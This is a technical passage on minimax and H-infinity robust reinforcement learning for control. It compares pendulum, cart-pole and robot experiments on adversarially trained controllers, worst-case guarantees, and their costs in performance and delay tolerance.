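On the simulated HalfCheetah, the MAGICS controller trained with A2C earned about 2.7 times the reward of the equal-rates controller. Wang and colleagues also trained controllers for a real Unitree Go-2 four-legged robot, using simulated pulls of up to 50 newtons. The MAGICS controller kept the robot upright for 25 seconds while a person pulled on it with a peak force above 120 newtons. A controller from an earlier adversarial method failed at a lower peak force. The person didn't apply identical pulls in both tests, so this is weaker evidence than the simulated matches.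 None of these tests shows that training reached a min-max solution, because a more damaging disturber may exist.

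## What the inverted-pendulum tests show

Researchers often test minimax methods on an inverted pendulum. It falls without control, so a bad controller fails within seconds. Near the upright position, the control problem has an exact solution, which researchers can use to check what an algorithm has learned. They can also introduce a model error of known size by changing the mass or the friction.

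Swinging the pendulum up from its hanging position also makes the task nonlinear. Kinjo (2014) writes in *Robust control of autonomous systems based on the linearly solvable Markov Game* that many studies use the pendulum to learn the basics of controlling nonlinear systems. In the mid-1990s Doya used swing-up with limited torque to test continuous-time reinforcement learning. A weak motor can't lift the pendulum directly, so the controller has to swing it back and forth to build up energy.

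The pendulum is also a favourable case for these methods, because a disturber acting at the pivot can have exactly the same effect as an error in the modelled mass. This is rarely possible on a running robot.

### Learned gains and the exact solution

Morimoto and Doya began with the linearised pendulum, using γ = 2 and an effort weight of 1. When they derived both the control and disturbance policies from the critic's gradient, the three entries of P converged to the solution of the discounted game Riccati equation within 300 trials. The actor-disturber-critic, which needs no model, learned two gains for each player that were close to the exact values.

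The learning rules pass this test. But the conditions were easy, since learning started from a stabilising controller and the critic had only three numbers to learn. The test also doesn't measure robustness, because the pendulum stayed the same throughout.

### Swinging up a heavier pendulum

For the swing-up, Morimoto and Doya used γ = 0.22 and a weight of 0.04 on effort. They trained a robust controller and a standard one on a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both learned to swing it up and hold it upright, and the standard controller needed fewer swings.

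Both controllers were then tested on a 3 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.3. Raising this heavier pendulum from the bottom to the top takes 59 joules instead of 20. It passes the bottom at about 6 radians per second, where friction now opposes it with a torque of up to 1.9 newton-metres. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up, but the standard controller failed.

The 2000 paper shows only this altered setting, with a single trajectory for each controller. Because the mass and friction changed together, the result doesn't show which made the standard controller fail. It also doesn't show whether a second training run would have given the same outcome.

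The chosen γ of 0.22 was demanding because it is only 10 percent above √0.04 = 0.2, the lower limit for any controller of the linearised pendulum without discounting. At the exact solution, the disturber would cancel 83 percent of the motor's torque, which is equivalent to training on a 5.8 kg pendulum, heavier than the 3 kg one used in the test. The robust controller's policy therefore suits a motor with about a sixth of the real one's strength, which may also be why it needed more swings at 1 kg.

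In a more informative test in his thesis, Morimoto trained controllers on a 1 kg pendulum with five values of γ, plus a standard controller, and found the heaviest pendulum each could swing up and hold. The last column of the table comes from a separate calculation. It linearises the swing-up reward near the top, ignores discounting, and gives the heaviest pendulum the resulting gains could hold up.

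| γ | Heaviest pendulum swung up and held | Heaviest pendulum the linear gains could hold |
|---|---|---|
| no disturber | 1.70 kg | 2.06 kg |
| 0.60 | 1.76 kg | 2.31 kg |
| 0.55 | 1.88 kg | 2.37 kg |
| 0.50 | 2.00 kg | 2.44 kg |
| 0.45 | 2.18 kg | 2.56 kg |
| 0.40 | 2.50 kg | 2.73 kg |

Every reduction in γ raised the mass that the controller could handle, as the theory predicts. The measured limits are 8 to 24 percent below the calculated ones, which is plausible because swinging the pendulum up is harder than holding it up and the learned critic is only approximate. The standard controller's limit was 1.70 kg, well below the 3 kg at which it failed in the earlier test. However, the table covers only one kind of model error and gives one limit for each setting, with no measure of variation between training runs.

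Morimoto and Doya also compared the learned value functions and found that the robust one has a sharper ridge along the swing-up trajectories. Since the torque is proportional to the slope of the value function, a sharper ridge makes the motor push the pendulum back towards the trajectory more strongly.

The learned value function can't be exactly right, though. The reward is never positive, and the disturber can always choose to do nothing, so the true value can't exceed zero at any state. But the scale on Morimoto's plot for the robust critic reaches +0.41. The proof of the L2-gain bound requires the corresponding cost to be nonnegative everywhere, so it doesn't cover this critic, and the controller's robustness is only an experimental result.

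The thesis also tests the actor-disturber-critic on the swing-up. With a mass of 1.3 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.2, its controller succeeded and an ordinary actor-critic controller failed. The change in mass is much smaller than in the main test, and the friction may have been harder to handle. Overcoming friction at the bottom of the swing takes about 1.3 newton-metres, compared with the learned controller's largest torque of about 3.8. The plotted disturber has almost the opposite shape to the controller, as expected from the closed-form policies when both players act at the pivot.

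The 2005 journal version adds a cart-pole test, in which the motor pushes a cart and the pendulum swings freely on top. Morimoto and Doya report that their method learned a robust swing-up policy there too.

### How strong the disturber should be

In *Robustness of linearly solvable Markov games employing inaccurate dynamics model*, Kinjo, Uchibe and Doya (2017) tested settings up to the strongest disturber that their method permits and found that the best setting depended on the task. Morimoto's table, by contrast, might suggest that a smaller γ is always better as long as it stays above the critical level.

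Their method makes the game easier to solve by choosing a special cost for control. The controller pays for how far it shifts the probabilities of the next state away from those of the uncontrolled system, and a parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the disturber's strength. The substitution ψ = exp(−(1 − α)V) then turns the nonlinear equation for the min-max value function V into a linear one:

ψ(x) = exp(−(1 − α)q(x)) · E₀[ψ(x′)]

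Here q is the cost of being in state x, and E₀ is the average over the next states of the uncontrolled system. At α = 0 there is no disturber. At α = 1 the substitution no longer works, but V itself satisfies a linear equation.

The parameter α has a direct counterpart in the H-infinity game. If Gaussian noise of scale σ acts on the pendulum's torque, the cost of each step works out as

q + (u² − w²/α)/(2σ²)

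The weight on disturbance energy is therefore 1/α times the weight on control effort, R, so α equals R/γ². α is also the fraction of the motor's torque that the disturber cancels. At α = 1 the disturber cancels all of it, which corresponds to the critical attenuation level of the linear pendulum. The value stays finite in the swing-up task because noise eventually carries even an uncontrolled pole to the goal, where the episode ends.

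In the first task, an agent crosses a grid world from a start to a goal. The shortest route is a narrow path between risky squares, which carry a penalty of 200 each, compared with 1 for an ordinary step. Wind sometimes moves the agent down instead of in its chosen direction. Kinjo and colleagues calculated one set of policies from a model without wind and another from a model with a 10 percent chance of wind, then tested both sets with the chance of wind ranging from 0 to 50 percent.

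Without a disturber, the policy took the narrow path, which performed best in still air but got rapidly worse as the wind increased. At α = 1, the policy avoided the risky squares. It performed worse in still air but was the most robust to wind, even when the model contained no wind.

The comparison probably overstates the disturber's contribution. Without a disturber, the policy took the narrow path even when its model included wind. The method lets the controller choose next-state probabilities directly, and the controller chose some probabilities close to 1 that no available action could produce in wind. An ordinary planner facing a 10 percent chance of a step with a penalty of 200 would probably have avoided the path without a disturber.

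The second task was a pendulum swing-up. Kinjo and colleagues trained the controllers at a mass of 1 kg and tested them at masses up to 2.5 kg in steps of 0.1 kg. They ran 50 episodes at each mass, each starting from the hanging position and lasting at most 100 seconds. All the controllers did worse as the mass rose. The one with α = 0 deteriorated quickly, and the one with α = 1 wasn't robust either. The controller with α = 0.75 did best, even at the training mass of 1 kg.

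The disturber improved performance even without model error, so it must have been helping with something else. Kinjo and colleagues attribute the poor result at α = 0 to errors in approximating the value function. The grid world has no such errors because a table can store the value of every square exactly. The pole's value function, however, was approximated by a weighted sum of 441 bell-shaped functions, and the disturber made the controller more tolerant of the approximation errors.

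Near α = 1, numerical errors take over. The controller's torque is

u = σ²Bᵀ∇ψ / ((1 − α)ψ)

As α approaches 1, ψ becomes nearly flat, so the formula divides a very small slope by a very small number. At α = 0.99, it multiplies any error in the slope by 100. Kinjo and colleagues also used the same bell-shaped functions at α = 1, where the equation is different, and they name this as another possible cause. The failure at α = 1 may therefore be due more to the solver than to the game.

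The two sets of pendulum results agree once they are on the same scale, though only roughly, because the noise and the state costs differ between the studies. Morimoto's table covers values of α from 0.11 to 0.25, where a stronger disturber still helps. Morimoto and Doya's main test uses α = 0.83, near the best setting Kinjo and colleagues found.

The model error also differs, because in Kinjo and colleagues' equation of motion the mass multiplies the pull of gravity but not the inertia. A heavier pole therefore falls faster, whereas a heavier physical pendulum falls at the same rate and responds less to the motor. Holding the pole at a given lean takes the same extra torque in both cases, but the controller has less time to apply it in Kinjo and colleagues' version.

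The noise scale σ also sets how heavily this method penalizes control effort. In Kinjo's thesis, in a test without a disturber, the penalty at σ = 1 was so high that the controller could not get the pendulum up within 60 seconds. The later tests used σ = 4, and a different value might have changed which α was best.

Kinjo and colleagues also replaced the true dynamics with models fitted to data from random control. One model was linear, so it couldn't represent how gravity's torque changes with the angle. The other added radial basis functions and was much more accurate. At α = 0, the controller from the linear model took far longer to swing the pole up than the others. The difference almost disappeared at α = 0.75 and 0.9, then grew again above 0.9. Errors from fitting a model are closer to how model error arises in practice than a deliberate change of mass, and these results support the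 same choice of a strong but not maximal disturber.

### Neural-network disturbers on a cart-pole

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on a pendulum on a cart, among other tasks. The controller pushes the cart, and the disturber applies a two-dimensional force to the centre of the pendulum. After 100 training iterations, the best policies trained with and without a disturber both reached the maximum score of 1000, with a standard deviation of zero, so the result can't show which method has better nominal performance. Pinto and colleagues call the task easy and leave out its learning curves.

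"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" also varies the mass after training and plots the average reward against it for the pendulum and three of the robots. It reports that RARL's policies generalise significantly better, but makes this claim about all four systems together and doesn't quantify the gain.

When the cart was still and the pole was leaning, the disturber pushed the pole further in the same direction, as the linear H-infinity disturber does. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed in the direction of the cart's motion. The controller then had to speed up to keep the cart under the pole, which could take the cart off the end of its track. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, because the controller could have recovered by slowing down.

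Lee and Lee tested CoDRA, which trains the disturber on the ratio of cost to disturbance energy, on a similar cart-pole. The cost at each step was θ² + 0.1x² + 0.001a², where θ is the pole's angle, x the cart's position and a the motor command. Episodes lasted four seconds and started with the pole almost upright. They trained every method with the learning algorithm DDPG and 20 random seeds. During training, the disturber could apply forces of up to 2.5 to the pole. They then evaluated each controller in 100 episodes per condition.

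They then removed the disturber and tested the controllers either by applying a constant sideways force of up to 6 to the pole or by changing the masses of the pole and cart without applying any force. The pole's mass ranged from a quarter to four times its training value, and the cart's from half to double. The table gives the average discounted cost, so lower is better. The last column gives each method's cost at its worst combination of masses.

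| Training method | No change | Constant force of 6 | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG alone | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Disturber sometimes replaces the action | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Disturber mixes into the action | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

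CoDRA was not the best method in any column. With no change to the pendulum, its average cost was three times that of DDPG alone. Domain randomisation did best at the worst masses, but its training had covered all the masses in the test, while CoDRA had trained at only one setting. Domain randomisation also had the highest cost under the strongest force, which its training had not covered.

These rankings are uncertain because the results varied greatly between seeds. CoDRA's nominal cost was 1.91 with a standard deviation of 3.92. A cost can't be negative, so a few bad training runs probably account for most of that average. Lee and Lee found no statistically significant difference between CoDRA and the best method in any of the four comparisons they tested on this pendulum. The comparison closest to significance was the average over all masses, where CoDRA's cost was 6.77 and domain randomisation's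 was 3.17.

Most methods had the most trouble with the lightest pole. On a pendulum with its motor at the pivot, however, the LQR controller tolerates any reduction in mass, and only an increase can make it fail. A robustness result for one kind of pendulum therefore may not hold for the other.

### A second link

The double pendulum has a second link on top of the first and is much harder to balance. Lee and Lee used the same kind of cost, but ended the episode with a penalty of 10 if the tip, which is 1.2 metres high when upright, fell to 1 metre. The disturber pushed on the upper link with a force of up to 5. The table compares CoDRA with whichever other method had the lowest average cost at each force.

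| Constant force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

Here CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force. Up to a force of 4, the differences were large compared with the variation between seeds. At 4, CoDRA's controllers fell in 8 percent of episodes, while the five methods in the main comparison fell in 54 to 100 percent. At 6, above the disturber's limit in training, CoDRA's controllers fell in 78 percent of episodes, and its lead over RARL was only marginally significant.

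Part of this advantage may come from better learning of the basic task rather than from robustness. With no disturbing force, DDPG on its own had about 30 times CoDRA's cost on the same pendulum it had trained on. It had evidently not learned the basic task well in the 100,000 training steps that every method received. A controller that struggles to balance an undisturbed pendulum will also do badly when something pushes it. CoDRA produced better controllers within this training budget, but the results can't separate better learning from better protection against disturbances. Training the other methods for longer would help to separate the two.

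Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained disturber would do the most harm to training. On the single pendulum, even DDPG alone recovers well from a push, and a fall doesn't end the episode. On the double pendulum, an unrestrained disturber can cause a fall from which the controller can't recover. This explanation fits both sets of results, but they can't confirm it because the two tasks differ in several ways.

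The mass test gave similar results, with one exception. Lee and Lee halved, kept or doubled the mass of each link, giving nine combinations. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of them. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, CoDRA's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the method in which a disturber sometimes replaces the controller's action.

That combination accounts for about three quarters of CoDRA's total cost over the nine combinations. Because of it, CoDRA's average cost of 0.89 is statistically indistinguishable from the 1.28 for training with random forces. The action-replacement method had nearly the same cost at all nine combinations, so it would probably beat CoDRA if the methods were judged by their worst combination, the criterion most similar to that of H-infinity control. Training against a disturbing force on the upper link did not protect the controller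 from every error in the masses.

### Constant, random and learned forces

The forces in these tests were constant, so they did not respond to the controller's weaknesses, unlike the trained disturbers that attacked controllers in the MAGICS match-ups. A constant force can still be severe. On the linear pendulum with an LQR controller, a steady push has the largest effect of any disturbance with the same energy. But Lee and Lee did not search for the most damaging force against each neural network, and they state that their test is not a worst-case evaluation. A controller that performs well under a constant force could still be vulnerable to one that changes direction at the wrong moments.

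Lee and Lee included training with random forces to test whether the disturber has to learn. At every step, they drew a sideways force from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 and applied it to the link that the disturber pushes. On the double pendulum, random-force training was the best alternative to CoDRA at forces up to 2 and in eight of the nine mass combinations. Without a second policy, it achieved part of CoDRA's improvement over DDPG alone. On the single pendulum, it had the highest cost at the worst masses.

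However, independent random forces largely cancel out over time. If the force at each step has a standard deviation of 3, the average over 50 steps has a standard deviation of only 0.42. A learned disturber can keep pushing in the same direction, as a constant test force and many model errors do. The comparison therefore shows that CoDRA's disturber is more useful than uncorrelated noise. It does not show whether a simpler scheme, such as drawing one random force per episode and holding it constant, would have worked as well.

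## What the worst-case guarantee covers and what it costs

An L2-gain bound would make it unnecessary to search for the most damaging disturbance. A policy that comes out of minimax training has such a bound only under certain conditions:

- The critic solves the HJI equation, or comes close enough at every state.
- Training does not discount future costs, or discounts them only weakly.
- If the bound rests on the trained disturber instead of the critic, no other disturber does more damage.
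- The model error enters where the disturber pushed, and its gain is below 1/γ.
- The motor can deliver any torque the policy asks for.

Unless a source is named, the pendulum figures below come from separate calculations that use the linearised 1 kg pendulum without friction and penalise only lean and torque.

### How wrong the critic may be

The dissipation inequality also shows what an imperfect policy costs. If the controller applies u* + e instead of u*, then

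dV/dt ≤ γ²wᵀw − zᵀz + eᵀRe

If eᵀRe is at most a fraction κ of zᵀz at every state, integrating from rest gives an L2 gain of at most γ/√(1 − κ). Small proportional errors raise this bound only slightly. For example, a controller whose torque is 10 percent too weak everywhere has κ = 0.012, which raises the bound from 2 to 2.01.

An error at the target itself is worse, because zᵀz should be zero there and any leftover torque breaks the condition. The controller then keeps pushing a pendulum that is already upright. *Optimal H∞ control based on stable manifold of discounted Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation* prevents this by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output everywhere. The paper proves that if the learned gradient of V is within ε of the true gradient throughout a region, and the slope of the learned gradient at the target is within ε of the true slope, the gain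 stays below γ plus a term proportional to ε.

It is hard to verify that ε is small. A temporal-difference error measures the mismatch only at visited states, and a low average can hide a large error elsewhere. The paper trains its network on computed solutions of the equation and penalises the largest error in the data as well as the average, but the data still don't limit the error between the sampled points.

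### Discounting

With a discount, the bound applies to discounted energy, which stays finite even if the error output keeps growing, as long as it grows more slowly than e^(t/(2τ)). For τ = 0.5 seconds, that limiting rate is a lean that doubles every 0.7 seconds. A discounted bound therefore does not by itself show that the pendulum stays up.

The same 2024 paper proves that a stabilising solution of the discounted equation exists near the target if some controller can meet γ and 1/τ is below the decay rate of the slowest motion under the undiscounted LQR controller. For the pendulum that rate is 3.13 per second, so τ must exceed 0.32 seconds. The theorem also needs some weight on the angular velocity, but a tiny one is enough and barely changes the result. Solving the discounted Riccati equation directly shows that stability is lost at almost the same τ, so the condition is hardly conservative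 here. The earlier limit of 0.16 seconds was for a pendulum without motor torque. Even a motor that only slows the fall keeps the discounted cost finite at longer time constants.

Stability of the 1 kg pendulum is still a weaker property than the original bound. The table shows the controller for γ = 2 at three discounts.

| Discount time constant τ | Torque per radian of lean | L2 gain without discounting | Heaviest pendulum balanced |
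|---|---|---|---|
| no discount | 26.2 | 1.60 | 2.67 kg |
| 1 s | 22.0 | 1.80 | 2.25 kg |
| 0.5 s | 17.8 | 2.22 | 1.82 kg |

At τ = 0.5 seconds, the controller solves the discounted game for γ = 2 exactly, but its undiscounted L2 gain is 2.22. It fails to balance a 1.9 kg pendulum, which an undiscounted bound of 2 would have guaranteed. A designer who trains with a discount should therefore measure the undiscounted gain afterwards.

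### A trained disturber is only one opponent

Neural-network methods such as RARL do not check the HJI equation, so their evidence of robustness is that the controller withstands the disturber. The damage done by any one disturber is a lower bound on the worst possible damage, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) point out in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* that attacks unlike those in training can still make such a policy fail.

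In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a disturber to push over a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, as it walked. The disturber could apply forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis, but could push sideways in only one direction. After fine-tuning the controller against these pushes, they trained a new disturber that could push both ways. It toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing from the side that the first one could not use. They created this gap deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such gaps arise. In ordinary training, though, a similar gap may arise because a disturber leaves one direction unused when another already works.

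Test results also depend on how thoroughly the tester searches for strong attacks. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 432 attackers with different settings against each of six defences. These attackers falsified the state a policy observes instead of pushing on the robot. The strongest 5 percent of settings against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5 percent against another, so a policy can look robust because the tester used settings that worked against a different defence.

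They then tested every policy against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. One of the defences alternates between training the policy and training an attacker, much as RARL does. On the simulated HalfCheetah, the policy trained this way earned a reward of about 5,400 without an attack and about 340 under the strongest attacker. Averages can hide such failures. In one comparison of five policies, the policy with the best mean over all attackers failed catastrophically against some of them.

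### Errors the disturber could not imitate

A controller that meets γ = 1.1 copes with an eleven-fold increase in mass, which might suggest that it copes better with everything. Suppose instead that the torque arrives T seconds late. The difference between a sinusoidal command and its delayed copy can reach twice the command's size, so this error has a gain of 2 however short the delay is. To cover it, the plain small-gain condition would need γ below 0.5, and no controller for this pendulum can get below 1. (Weighting the error by frequency, as for the slow motor earlier, can still certify short delays.)

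The tolerance for delay shrinks as γ falls, because the stronger controllers react harder to old information. The LQR controller stays stable with delays up to 0.19 seconds, the γ = 2 controller up to 0.15 seconds and the γ = 1.1 controller only up to 0.04 seconds. Training against a disturber that only adds torque at the pivot therefore makes the controller more robust to mass but less robust to delay.

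### Torque limits

The linear theory assumes that doubling the lean doubles the torque. The motor on Barbara and colleagues' test pendulum can apply at most 1 newton-metre in either direction. With the same limit, the motor on the 1 kg pendulum used here cannot recover from a lean at rest of more than 0.10 radians (about 6 degrees), because gravity's torque then exceeds the motor's maximum.

A push of 3 newton-metres for 0.13 seconds topples this pendulum even if the motor opposes it at full strength from the start. The push has finite energy, but on the linearised model the lean then grows without bound. So no controller using this motor has a finite L2 gain over all disturbances. A gain bound can hold only for disturbances below some size, which the designer has to establish separately.

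Lowering γ makes the controller reach the motor's torque limit at a smaller lean. The LQR controller commands the full newton-metre at a lean of 2.9 degrees, and the γ = 1.1 controller does so at half a degree. Beyond these angles, the motor can't produce the torque required by the gains from the Riccati equation.

### Guaranteed and actual range of masses

Even when every condition holds, the guaranteed range can differ from the actual one. The table compares the two for three controllers. The second column uses the γ the designer specified, and the third uses the L2 gain the finished controller achieves, which can be lower.

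| Controller | Covered by the requested γ | Covered by the achieved gain | Actually balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | none requested | 0.67–2.0 kg | up to 2.0 kg |
| γ = 2 | 0.67–2.0 kg | 0.62–2.67 kg | up to 2.67 kg |
| γ = 1.1 | 0.52–11.0 kg | 0.52–11.5 kg | up to 11.5 kg |

At γ = 2, the theorem guarantees nothing beyond what LQR already provides, because LQR's own stability margin extends to 2.0 kg. The game's controller does balance heavier pendulums, but the designer learns this only by measuring its achieved gain, which is 1.60. With that gain, the theorem's upper mass limit is almost exact and its lower limit is too cautious, as they were for LQR.

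The guarantee greatly understates the range of rod lengths the controller can handle. At γ = 2 the theorem covers lengths within about 5 percent of 1 metre, but the controller balances a rod of any length up to 2.67 metres. Lengthening the rod reduces the angular accelerations due to gravity and the motor in a fixed relation to each other. The theorem also allows for the worst combination of these two changes, which can't occur in a real rod.

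### What robustness costs

Near the critical attenuation level, the disturber cancels almost all of the controller's effort. On the pendulum, it cancels a fraction 1/γ² of the motor's torque, so at γ = 1.01 the motor must produce about 50 times as much torque as it would without the disturber to achieve the same net torque.

Lee and colleagues give the general form in discrete time, for a disturbance that adds directly to the next state. The controller acts as if the cost of the next state were not P but

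M = P + P(γ²I − P)⁻¹P

With one state, this is M = γ²P/(γ² − P). If γ² is 10, M is 10 when P is 5 but 90 when P is 9. As P approaches γ², the penalty on any remaining deviation grows without limit, so the controller uses as much effort as it takes to remove it. In a one-state system, the gain then levels off at the value that returns the state to zero in a single step. Continuous time has no shortest step, so the pendulum's gains have no such upper limit.

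High gains are a drawback when the pendulum matches the model and random noise is the only disturbance. The table gives the average running cost under white torque noise of unit strength and repeats the delays given above.

| Controller | Torque per radian of lean | Cost under random noise | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 19.7 | 6.3 | 0.19 s |
| γ = 2 | 26.2 | 6.7 | 0.15 s |
| γ = 1.1 | 113 | 19.8 | 0.04 s |

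The loss of nominal performance is 7 percent at γ = 2 but more than 200 percent at γ = 1.1. As γ increases, the extra cost over LQR falls from 0.42 at γ = 2 to 0.024 at γ = 4 and 0.0015 at γ = 8, so each doubling of γ divides it by about 16.

Lee and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. For γ sufficiently above the critical level, their upper and lower bounds on the extra cost of robustness both fall in proportion to γ⁻⁴. The upper bound also depends on controllability, which is how far a given amount of control energy can move the state in its hardest direction. The extra cost may be larger when that direction is harder to reach. The lower bound grows with how easily disturbances can move the system under its ordinary LQR controller.

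One experiment varied controllability in a system with a position and a velocity, where the input changes only the velocity. The parameter ρ sets how much the velocity changes the position in each step. As ρ fell from 1.2 to 0.3, the gap between the robust and standard controllers' costs grew steadily. An engineer might therefore reduce this gap by adding or moving a motor instead of accepting a larger γ.

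Lee and colleagues' robust controller gave up little performance on a linearised model of a Boeing 747. Under purely random noise, the standard controller did best and the robust controller was close behind. When the noise also had a slowly varying average, the robust controller did best, even though the disturbance wasn't chosen to do harm. As expected, it also did best against the worst-case disturbance it was designed for.

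### Whether the worst case is worth preparing for

The main argument for worst-case design is that it needs no probabilities. An engineer who has never seen the real machine can often say that its mass is at most double the model's, but not how likely each mass is. The worst-case guarantee also covers errors correlated with the controller's own actions. It is also useful when a single fall would destroy the robot, since a good average over many runs is then of little use.

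Critics reply that the designer gives up performance to protect against disturbances that never occur. The objection is reasonable for the pendulum if its mass is known to within 10 percent. LQR already tolerates an error of that size, so choosing γ = 1.1 would triple the quadratic cost due to noise and remove most of the tolerance for delay, for no benefit.

The simplest remedy is a larger γ, which is effective because, under the γ⁻⁴ law, most of the performance loss occurs close to the critical level. But the designer then needs a rough idea of the error's size, which is some of the knowledge that worst-case design was supposed to make unnecessary. Tuning γ also doesn't change the kind of disturbance allowed, so at any γ the disturber can still imitate gravity and motor effects that no single rod could produce together.

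Modeling the uncertainty as structured excludes such impossible cases. Engineers use μ-analysis to account for this structure in a finished linear controller. Reinforcement learning can account for similar structure during training by letting the opponent choose physical parameters instead of forces.

### Choosing the worst model from a set

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model of reinforcement learning by a set of models. The policy maximises its reward under the worst model in the set. If the opponent may choose a new model at every step, the value function satisfies

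V(s) = max over actions a, min over models p of [ r(s, a) + β E_p V(s′) ]

where E_p is the average over next states under model p. This resembles the min-max equation for disturbances, but the set itself restrains the opponent, so there is no energy price.

A set of possible models is the better description when the error is a wrong mass or rod length. A set of pendulums with masses from 1 to 3 kg contains exactly the cases the designer is worried about, and if only one or two parameters are unknown, a tester can check the whole range on a grid. Such a set is less suitable for describing gusts, pushes or dynamics missing from the simulator.

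Letting the opponent choose anew at every step can still be too pessimistic, because a real pendulum does not get heavier whenever it leans. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Sato and colleagues therefore keep the parameters fixed during each episode. Their method is meant for cases such as mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from one another, or one arm that ages slowly.

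Their algorithm, M2TD3, has a critic that estimates the value of an action in a given state for given parameters ω. It repeats these steps:

1. Run an episode in the simulator with parameters drawn at random, at first from the whole set and later from around the current candidates for the worst ω.
2. Update the critic from stored data, which include the ω of each episode.
3. Find the candidate for which the critic predicts the lowest value. Change the policy to raise that value, and at the same time change the candidate to lower it.
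4. Replace any candidate that has come too close to another or is rarely the worst.

The algorithm keeps five candidates because a single one can get stuck at a local minimum, leaving the policy robust only to nearby parameters. On a cart-pole with an unknown pole mass, using one candidate instead of five lowered the worst-case reward from 822 to 577, although both figures varied considerably between training runs.

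Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with domain randomisation on 19 simulated tasks with one to three unknown parameters, training each method ten times per task. M2TD3 had the higher worst-case reward on 13 tasks, and domain randomisation had the higher average reward on 13. On the cart-pole with unknown pole mass, M2TD3 had a worst-case reward of 822, against 318 for domain randomisation, and a slightly higher average. Domain randomisation did well at most masses but poorly with light poles. With a second unknown parameter, M2TD3 still had the higher worst-case reward (356 against 57), but its average was lower (613 against 918).

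When Tanabe and colleagues narrowed the parameter ranges for HalfCheetah and Hopper, domain randomisation, which optimises average reward, achieved a higher worst-case reward than max-min training on both. An exact max-min solution would have done at least as well, so the training must not have found one. If performance hardly varies over the range, a method that optimises the average well can achieve a higher worst-case reward than a poorly optimised max-min method.

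When its opponent chose the parameters, RARL did much worse than M2TD3, with a worst-case reward of 153 on the cart-pole. Some of that difference comes from the learning algorithm, since this version of RARL used the older DDPG. M2TD3's approach scored 649 with DDPG. A related DDPG method, whose opponent in effect picks new parameters at every step, scored 109. This fits the concern that such an opponent is too strong for errors that stay constant.

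### Projecting a network's actions onto a safe set

M2TD3 still gives no proof about the finished policy. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, obtain one by correcting the network's output before it reaches the motor. Robust control theory first supplies a matrix P, for which V(x) = xᵀPx acts as a measure of distance from the target. At each state, the safe actions are those for which

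dV/dt ≤ −λV for every disturbance within the assumed bound

where λ is the required rate of decay. If the network proposes a safe action, the system applies it. Otherwise it applies the nearest safe one.

Suppose the pendulum's mass may be anything from 2/3 to 2 kg, so that |w| ≤ ½|u|. Let V be the value function of the γ = 2 game and λ be 1 per second. When the pendulum is still and leans 0.1 radians, the worst disturbance cancels half the motor's torque, and every torque at or below −2.27 newton-metres is safe. A proposed torque of −3 passes unchanged, while one of −1.5 becomes −2.27.

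For the bounds considered, the safe set is convex and never empty, and the correction is differentiable. Any standard algorithm can therefore train the network with the correction in place, and the system remains stable during training as well. A badly trained network may still perform poorly, but it cannot destabilise the system while the assumed bound holds, whereas a network trained against a disturber can.

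Donti and colleagues compared projected networks with RARL and a robust linear controller on five simulated systems. The table gives each controller's average loss, first under ordinary conditions and then under a disturbance optimised against that controller. Lower values are better. The projected network shown is the one trained with PPO.

| System | Robust linear | RARL | Projected network |
|---|---|---|---|
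| Random system, error bound independent of the control | 253 / 1009 | 27 / unstable | 33 / 2321 |
| Random system, error bound dependent on the control | 199 / 1900 | 147 / unstable | 80 / 1669 |
| Cart-pole | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Planar quadrotor | 13.8 / 64.8 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

RARL became unstable on both random systems, although the disturbances stayed within the assumed bound. The projected network stayed stable on all five systems and outperformed the robust linear controller on each of them under ordinary conditions. Its guarantee covers stability but does not limit the size of the loss. On the microgrid, the network's loss under attack was about four times RARL's and nine times the linear controller's.

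Like the small-gain theorem, the method also requires knowing where the error enters and how large it can be. For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, the assumed error covers the difference between the true dynamics and a linear model. That bound holds only near the target, so a pendulum hanging straight down would be far outside the region it covers. Donti and colleagues chose starting states from which their controllers provably never leave this region.

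### Limiting how sharply a policy can react

Barbara and colleagues build a different limit into the network. A policy π has a Lipschitz bound Λ if

|π(x₁) − π(x₂)| ≤ Λ |x₁ − x₂| for all states x₁ and x₂

If the policy network has Lipschitz bound Λ, a sensor error of size n changes the action by at most Λn, whether the error is accidental or deliberate. The network's layers are built to satisfy the bound for any choice of weights, so it holds regardless of how training turns out.

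They tested it on a pendulum swing-up, where the unconstrained policy switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and the other. A network with Λ = 4 smoothed these switches with little loss of nominal performance, earning a reward of −157 against −153 for the unconstrained policy. The smoother policy still held the pendulum upright when they delayed the measurements by 0.1 seconds, and did so with small oscillations when they falsified the measurements. The unconstrained policy failed in both cases. Performance suffered at Λ = 3, probably because a good swing-up needs some abrupt changes of torque.

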